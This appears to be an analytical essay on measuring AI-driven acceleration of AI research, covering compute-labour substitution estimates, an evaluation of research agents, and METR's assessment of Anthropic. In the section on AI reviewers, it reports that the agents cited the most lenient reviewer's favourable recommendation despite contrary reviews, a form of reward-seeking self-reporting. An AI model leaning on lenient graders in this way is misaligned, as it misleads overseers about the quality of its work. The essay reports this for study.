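*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*K* is research compute, *L* is cognitive labour (the thinking that people and AI systems do), and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), is above 1 when compute and labour are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements. At exactly 1, the function becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). The earlier calculation, in which labour made up a third of research effort, used this form. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weight on both.

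| *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Whitfill and Wu put this function into Jones's equation and work out when automated research would cause explosive growth with a fixed number of chips. If *σ* is above 1, growth explodes when *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1, meaning returns to research are above 1. If *σ* is 1, the fixed number of chips limits part of the gain, and the condition tightens to *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling and growth explodes only when *φ* alone exceeds 1. With *φ* above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

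The estimate of *σ* is based on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per employee. If a 1 per cent rise in relative wages leads to 2 per cent more compute per employee, *σ* is 2. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, compute prices from chip rental rates, and wages from financial statements or, where those were missing, sources such as job advertisements.

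This method gives a *σ* of 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. But a laboratory may need a certain number of large experiments rather than a certain amount of compute, and large experiments become more expensive as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimate a version that replaces *K* with the number of experiments near the size of the largest model:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

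The factor *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. A company with three times as much compute for research as for its largest training run can run three full-size experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run 3,000 of them. In this version, the estimate of *σ* is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

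The two versions get opposite results from the same data because they treat different things as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If full-size experiments are the input, companies appear to have spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

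Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. The estimates would not be affected if the true ratio were different but constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The assumption also implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second version especially fragile. The first version is sensitive too, since another way of calculating compute prices lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

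Even if experiments and labour are complements, AI could get around the bottleneck by raising *x*. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* fixed, which assumes that AI never becomes better than people at learning from small experiments. Their version with full-size experiments also assumes that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments, because full-size experiments get larger as algorithms improve. A laboratory could stop enlarging its biggest model for a while and use the more efficient algorithms to run more experiments on the same chips.

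### Two questions that agents could not answer

The production function treats all cognitive labour as equally good. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI agents do research when they have to plan it as well as carry it out. In this "shadow evaluation", agents received the questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers, so they couldn't find the answers online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' answers.

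An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two papers. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about how to detect when a tabular model's incoming data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent had six days for each paper, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for GPUs and full web access. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

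The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and both graders found their initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents were poor at interpreting results. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small data sets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the effect didn't appear. Small tests often miss real effects, so this procedure tends to discard good ideas and keep the least interesting one. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that nothing of the kind could work, a conclusion that one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

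Neither agent started again, although both left more than half of their model credit unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. They did not invent results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, went wrong in similar ways, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

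Two questions can't establish how often agents fail. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30 per cent of such questions, they would still fail on both about half the time. Thirty per cent was the median chance of acceptance that 12 of the project's collaborators predicted before they saw any results. The repeat with another model helps to rule out a software fault but doesn't add a new question.

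Some features of the test may have put the agents at a disadvantage. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing. Human teams can abandon such projects before submitting anything, so submitted papers make human research look more successful than it is. Finally, the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

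The results would also matter less if AI companies make most of their progress by improving well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. An agent that can do all the engineering but can't choose a research direction would still save researchers a great deal of time.

### Good decisions within a project

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions looks more favourable. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. These were decisions within projects that already had a question and a plan. An agent could do well on most of them and still fail, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, at the rarer decision to abandon the plan.

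The 64 per cent also depends on how Anthropic selected the decisions. Suppose a person and a model each choose the right option 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other, so that neither has an advantage over all decisions. If the sample includes more moments when a project was about to run into trouble, the person might be wrong in 43 per cent of the cases instead of 30. The model would then be right in 64 per cent of the cases where only one of them was, without being any better. A modest selection bias would therefore be enough to produce the whole advantage, though this doesn't show that Anthropic's sample had one.

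The rise from 50 to 64 per cent is better evidence than the 64 per cent figure alone, because the same bias would have helped the older models too, as long as they faced similar decisions. It is also hard to judge who was right, because researchers see only the result of the choice they made and have to guess how the other would have turned out, unless somebody runs both experiments. Running both is expensive for the decisions that matter most, such as whether to spend two months on a large training run.

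### Cheap results and slow assessment

AI can make results cheap to produce while people still need a long time to assess them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August 2026 and gave the cost of the computing used to find them as roughly $2,000. According to Scientific American, experts then spent days studying the almost 250-page paper. The $2,000 covers only the successes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

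Suppose AI systems produced 1,000 such results a year, and a specialist needed a week to decide whether each one was new and interesting. The work would occupy about 20 people full time. Mathematicians can share it, but only a few know any given topic well enough to help.

### What cheaper checks get wrong

Laboratories already have several ways to avoid the most expensive checks, and the most common is to experiment on small models. A run with a thousandth of the compute costs about a thousandth as much, so a team can try many ideas before it pays for a large run. But a gain in a small model may not carry over to a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one in a tiny model, but its relative efficiency rises 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.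 At a thousand times the compute, it would be about twice as efficient as the old one, but a team that tested it only on the tiny model would have rejected it.

Testing at several small sizes would reveal the trend, but a small error in it would grow when researchers extended it to larger sizes. If the true rise per tenfold increase in compute lay between 1.4 and 1.8, the method's efficiency at a thousand times the compute would be between 1.4 and 2.9 times that of the old one. A similar error occurred in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues used small training runs to work out how to divide extra compute between bigger models and more data, and recommended too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022. The two rules give similar results at the scale of the original experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the old one would have wasted almost three quarters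 of the compute at 2023 levels.

Better experimental design gets more information from the same compute. Suppose a team wants to test seven changes. It could train one model on the old recipe and one with each change, eight runs in total. Or it could put about half of the changes into each run in a balanced pattern, so that every run contributes to the estimate for every change. Eight balanced runs give estimates as precise as 32 runs of the simpler design. Thinking clearly replaces compute here, and an AI system that was good at experimental design would raise *σ*.

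The saving depends on the changes having the same effect in combination as alone. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 22-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only an 8-fold one. Changes might also strengthen each other. Willison quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, claiming that each new "compute multiplier", a discovery that gets more from the same compute, adds to the value of earlier ones. If either kind of interaction is common, a team using an efficient design can credit the wrong change and find out only when it trains a model with all of them.

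Mathematicians can avoid much of the human checking by formalising their proofs. OpenAI ran one of its models on ten research-level problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues) proposes making up for models' unreliability by having them write formal proofs. A computer can then reject failed attempts without taking up a mathematician's time.

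A formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

Formalisation is less useful for most AI research. A proof can establish that a faster kernel gives the same answers as the old one, but nobody can yet prove that a new architecture will learn better from text, because that depends on the data and on details of training that nobody can describe precisely enough for a useful proof.

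Simulation replaces a slow or rare event with an artificial one. To test whether a method notices that its data have changed, a researcher can wait for real data to change or alter some data deliberately. Altered data are easy to produce, and the researcher knows exactly what changed and when. But the method may learn to detect the alteration and miss the changes that happen in practice. Kirgis and colleagues' agent used artificial changes for most of its work on this question and real ones only in a final set of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol did better because it found a data set that had changed naturally. A simulation can be trusted only as far as somebody has compared it with reality, so some of the checking happens earlier but still has to be done.

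An AI reviewer is the most promising substitute for human judgement of a paper's importance. A review costs a few dollars and takes minutes, whereas a conference takes months. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in up to 15 rounds of revision, and its final reports identified many of the same problems as the human experts. A reliable reviewer could also be used to train models on open-ended research, by rewarding work it rates highly.

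The reviewer was too generous, mostly choosing "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports even though the other reviewers disagreed. An agent that can choose among reviewers has an incentive to rely on the most lenient one, and training on a lenient reviewer's scores would strengthen that habit.

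Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would do as well in this experiment as a good one. A better test would give the reviewer strong and weak papers, with the authors' names removed, and compare its ratings with those of several experts. The test could include older papers whose importance is now clear, but only if the reviewer's training data ended before they became well known.

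## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Agents have made kernels faster but have failed to write acceptable NeurIPS papers. Each task is only part of AI research, so neither result shows how much AI speeds up the whole. To find out, people have measured how much code researchers write, how fast they work, what their work is worth, how much research a company does and how quickly its models improve. The figures differ widely. At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold, but the best outside estimate is that its models improve about twice as fast as before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

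### From merged code to a faster researcher

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain. An agent may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

Merged code has at least passed a review, which is harder than passing automated checks. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that recent agents wrote and that passed the benchmark's tests. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality if reviewers look less closely, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

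Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large gain. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

For example, suppose a researcher used to spend half her time writing code and half on other work, and her research output is the square root of the product of the amounts of code and other work she completes. This is the production function from the last section with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Dividing her time equally still maximizes her output, so if she now produces eight times as much code, she is writing it eight times as fast. Her research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

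If code can more easily replace other work, with an elasticity of 2, she spends most of her time coding because AI helps there. Agents then only have to make her coding 4.8 times as fast for her to produce eight times as much code. Her output rises to 2.9 times its original level, almost the same as under the previous assumption.

The answer depends much more on how much of her time coding took before agents arrived and on whether the new code is as useful as the old. If coding took only a quarter of her time instead of half, the first calculation gives a gain of 1.7 times instead of 2.8. If coding took half her time but half of the new lines are padding, it gives a gain of 2 times.

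Readers of Kwa's post on LessWrong also pointed out that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, and that work used to take half the day, even instant coding can only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had once taken at least seven eighths of the day. Either other work is not such a strict bottleneck, or people now write a lot of code that they would not have bothered with before. As an example of the second possibility, one reader said his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

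### How fast people work and what their work is worth

Asking people how much faster they work avoids counting lines of code, but the answers are even less consistent. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

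The earlier claim of a fourfold gain can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. A company has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if its AI tools are worth as much to it as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, on everything from coding to meetings. According to the article, a gain of that size is very unlikely. An employee who does half of her work four times as fast and the rest at her usual speed finishes all of it only 1.6 times as fast.

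*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, similarly estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. The rise came partly from better models, and partly from people learning to use them and moving to work where AI helps more.

Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also cited its own research showing that people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions.

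A 2025 METR trial is the clearest example of poor calibration. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Those tools are now old, so we can learn little from the trial about present agents. Repeating it has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some decline to take part, and others withhold the tasks on which they would most miss it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then saves her a quarter of her total time, which makes her 1.33 times as fast. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, she will appear only 1.09 times as fast in the trial. Randomly assigning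 the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because the trial still leaves out most of the tasks that AI speeds up.

Selection can also inflate estimates. Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, and treated the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain. An agent might do in ten minutes a task that would have taken a person three hours, but it saves that person's three hours only if someone would otherwise have spent them on the task.

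For the same reason, speed can increase more than value. If an analyst used to make one important chart a week and now also makes four that her colleagues look at only once, she produces five times as many charts but not five times as much value. METR therefore asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers were the gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier, and respondents expected them to grow. METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt gains of this size. The survey still relies on self-reports, but value is closer to what an employer wants than lines of code or hours saved.

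### From one person to a company's research

Doubling the valuable work each researcher does does not necessarily double a company's research, because experiments also need chips. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The added experiments are probably less valuable on average than those people ran anyway, because nobody previously thought they were worth a day or two of work.

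Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of AI research and development across the whole company that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the company works. If that 26 per cent took no staff time and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also assists with the rest. The work that is easiest to hand over may also be the least important.

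Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate Claude's role in planning a project when a person had made the crucial choice in a conversation that left no record. If this error stayed constant, the rise in the ratings would still be informative, though their level would be wrong. But the error could grow as agents write more of the records. People could check for this by rating a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings.

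Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the index projects that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes this extrapolation as one of several methods that point to similar dates. The extrapolation rests on about half a year of ratings, and the early part of a rise from zero does not show where it will level off.

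Chan and colleagues propose another measure, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. This share should rise as AI systems take over work from employees, and a company can calculate it from its accounts without surveying employees about their productivity. The share would also rise if the company bought more chips for larger training runs, so the measure would be most useful if companies separately reported the cost of running AI systems that do research.

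### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research effort matters because it should lead to better models, and a company can measure how quickly its models improve without knowing what any employee contributed. The most thorough attempt at this measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR relied on Anthropic's records of the unreleased models' scores and did not ask to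 test those models itself.

The central measurement is METR's estimate that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to a passage from the assessment quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

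Based on everything they saw, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range allows for errors that the confidence interval leaves out.

A faster trend can be hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, except that one model brings an extra 8 points at once. In the year that includes the jump, the models gain 23 points, and progress seems to be 1.5 times as fast as usual. Over two years they gain 38 points, and it seems only 1.3 times as fast. An estimate that reflects a single jump should therefore fall as newer models arrive.

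When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored well above the old trend, but the company's early estimates of the speedup varied widely depending on when it assumed the faster trend began. Progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate is higher mainly because it bases the new trend on only a couple of months.

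METR could include unreleased models in its estimate. The assessment calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training finished between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that released and unreleased models would share a timeline. The estimated speed-up increased when METR included the unreleased models, which makes a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

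METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, progress in methods and data must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose compute used to contribute half of the yearly gain, and methods and data the other half. If compute still contributes the same amount, methods and data must contribute three times as much as before for the total gain to double.

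The reason for faster progress in methods is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's added contribution. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the most important cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. The 80 per cent figure is an informed opinion, because nobody can observe the same company over the same year without AI.

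AI contributes mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". A speedup of this size also doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, since a loop too weak to sustain itself could eventually double the pace.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It considered data, the supply of better algorithms, and compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck. This bears directly on the argument that costly experiments will slow the loop. But METR is not confident in its finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

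### How far the estimate can be trusted

Outsiders cannot check much of the most important evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

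Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Both reasons may be good, but the redactions leave the public unable to tell whether an acceleration was caused by AI or by, say, a better source of training data.

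The published statistics are more uncertain than the confidence interval is wide enough to show. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not METR's choices about which models to include or how to turn test results into an index. An index has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. A model that solves 95 per cent of the problems on a test is better than one that solves 90 per cent, but how much better depends on how hard the last few problems are. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as Anthropic's models approach the top of its benchmarks.

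The AECI also measures the kind of work AI systems improve at fastest. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. An index of gradable tasks would rise quickly in a loop where checking results takes few resources, even if models got no better at choosing research directions. If half of what matters improves twice as fast and the other half improves at the same pace as before, the overall pace is only 1.5 times what it was.

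The comparison depends on the old rate as much as on the new one. In Anthropic's fits, the earlier trend is about 15 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 28 points. If the company had an unusually slow period before late 2025, or if its early scores understate what its models could do, a fairer baseline might be 20 points a year. Recent progress would then be 1.4 times as fast as that baseline.

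METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. In either case, the assessment covers only Anthropic, and a doubling there does not mean that the whole industry is moving twice as fast.

Some of these errors could also make the estimate too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. If it does, an average over a year would understate the pace at the end of that year. The possible errors are therefore no reason to assume that nothing has changed. Most of METR's alternative analyses still show some acceleration, and most of the team concluded from the hidden evidence that it was real.

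METR's independence also had limits. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR adds that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

### Why other estimates are lower

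Anthropic had published smaller figures weeks before. In the public version of its August risk report, which Brinsa quotes, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

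| Estimate | Models or activity covered | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | The company's research, as sped up by AI | Less than 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic's progress | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 |
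| METR, November 2026 | Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The figures of 1.7 and 1.9 differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these scored above what the older trend predicted. Infobae reports that METR itself gives this reason. Both figures lie well within METR's confidence interval, so they don't contradict each other.

The August statement is closer to METR's result than it appears. In the private version of the risk report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company's overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

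A difference of a few hundredths matters only because Anthropic's policy attaches importance to a doubling. METR agrees in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No available measurement is precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below 2.

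The definitions also differ. The August report was about how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's main figure is the change in pace from all causes. If the pace of Anthropic's research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, someone could accept METR's estimate in full and still say that AI has not made the research twice as fast. The word "sustained" adds a further condition, because a few strong models in a row can raise the measured pace for months before anyone can tell whether the increase will last.

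Ramez Naam, a technology writer, takes a more sceptical view in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His essay predates METR's assessment and concerns a different company. More importantly, OpenAI's tasks come from actual research, while the AECI combines scores on tasks with clear specifications. Models can get better at clearly specified tasks without getting better at real research tasks. For example, Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments but misread the results.

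Naam's reading and METR's could therefore both be right. If they are, the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from people who use AI to write code and run experiments, and it will depend on those people as long as results on real research stay flat. To test this, Anthropic could give each new model the same set of unfinished research problems, have specialists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and publish the grades next to the model's AECI score.

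## Telling faster progress from a wrong forecasting model

A forecaster who learns that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before can keep her account of how AI develops and move all her dates earlier, or she can conclude that the account was wrong. Both responses fit the steeper trend, but they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

### The same path at a higher speed

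Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of AI at date *t*. A forecast of *C* needs an estimate of *τ* (tau), the amount of effective research that people and AI systems will have completed by then. It also needs a function *F*, which gives the capability that this much research produces:

*C*(*t*) = *F*(*τ*(*t*))

If we measure *τ* in years of research at the old pace, it used to grow by 1 each year. When research becomes twice as fast, *τ* grows by 2 each year. *F* is still correct, but capability passes through the same levels in half the time.

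*F* can be wrong in several ways. The forecaster may have chosen the wrong shape for it, such as a straight line when the true path curves upwards. She may have left out an input, such as the size of the largest training run, so that *F* misses a jump in capability when a company spends more on chips, even though its research is no faster. Or the index she follows may have stopped tracking the ability she wants to forecast.

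The table shows why the difference matters. It lists invented dates that a forecaster might have chosen at the start of 2026, and how those dates would change if research then doubled in speed, either everywhere or only where a program can check the results.

| Event | Original forecast | All research twice as fast | Only easily checked research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete week-long programming projects | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
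| Agents write acceptable papers on open-ended questions | 2030 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Agents prove famous conjectures, with formal proofs | 2032 | 2029 | 2029 |

If all research speeds up, the forecaster needs new dates but can keep the order of events. But if only easily checked research speeds up, capable AI mathematicians arrive before capable AI researchers. A plan that relied on the opposite order would then fail, even with its dates corrected for the faster pace.

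Compression applies only to events that depend on research. Building a power station or passing a law takes as long as before. So even a forecaster with the right *F* would have to reconsider which power stations and laws come before a given AI system and which come after it.

A forecaster can also make *F* impossible to refute. If the index rises by two years' worth in one year, she can always say that two years' worth of research took place. To test *F*, she has to measure *τ* without using the index, for example from the number of useful experiments or the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

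Another test compares gains in two abilities, regardless of how long they took. If programming used to gain 10 points for every 6 in research judgement, faster progress alone should not change that ratio. If programming now gains 20 points while judgement gains 6, something other than speed must have changed. A constant ratio is weaker evidence of faster progress, because a bigger training run might also raise both abilities together.

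### Four explanations of one steep year

An index that had been rising 15 points a year rose 30 in the latest year. A second measure, based on work that experts have to grade, had also been rising 15 points a year, but its results for the latest year are not in yet. The table shows what different explanations imply. The compounding row assumes that each year's gain is 50% larger than the last.

| Explanation | Index, this year | Index, next year | Index, year after | Expert-graded measure, next year |
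|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed-up | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Compounding | 30 | 45 | 68 | 45 |
| One-off jump | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gain confined to easily checked tasks | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

All four give the same figure for this year, so past index data can't show which is right, but their forecasts differ greatly. If an important ability requires another 60 points on the index, it arrives in two years with a constant speed-up, in a little over one year with compounding, and in four years after a one-off jump. If the gain is confined to easily checked tasks, the index still rises 60 points in two years, but the ability may not arrive with it.

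A constant speed-up is the simplest case of a faster clock. With compounding, *F* can still be right, but the forecaster must also predict how *τ* will speed up, and her dates will keep moving closer. A one-off jump of 15 extra points brings every later date forward by one year but does not change the pace.

None of this shows whether the loop can sustain itself. A loop strength of 0.5 would also lead to a constant doubled pace, and the rise to that pace could easily be mistaken for compounding.

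### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up by comparing eight curves. One is a straight line. Another is a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third is a straight line that may bend once. The other five get steeper over time, some only slightly. The steepest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

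A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For example, if yearly scores are 100, 115 and 132, a quadratic curve passes exactly through all three and predicts 151 for the next year, while the best straight line misses each slightly and predicts about 148. If the next score is 147, the straight line forecast better. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

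Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The pair of lines gave the best predictions on all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

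The faster progress seems to come from a change of method rather than from AI speeding up its own development. Within a few months in 2024, developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let models use more compute while answering. This was before coding agents could have contributed much to the research. A straight line drawn through the data up to 2023 would have forecast too little progress, but that error would not have shown that researchers were working two or three times as fast. Researchers working at their usual pace may have found a method with more room for improvement.

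She also couldn't have used the best-fitting pair of lines at the time, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit the second line to. The curve that best fits past data is therefore little help in predicting the next change of method. Its fit also doesn't rule out that AI has contributed to progress since then. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so it already includes much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found, and the later doubling is in addition to that.

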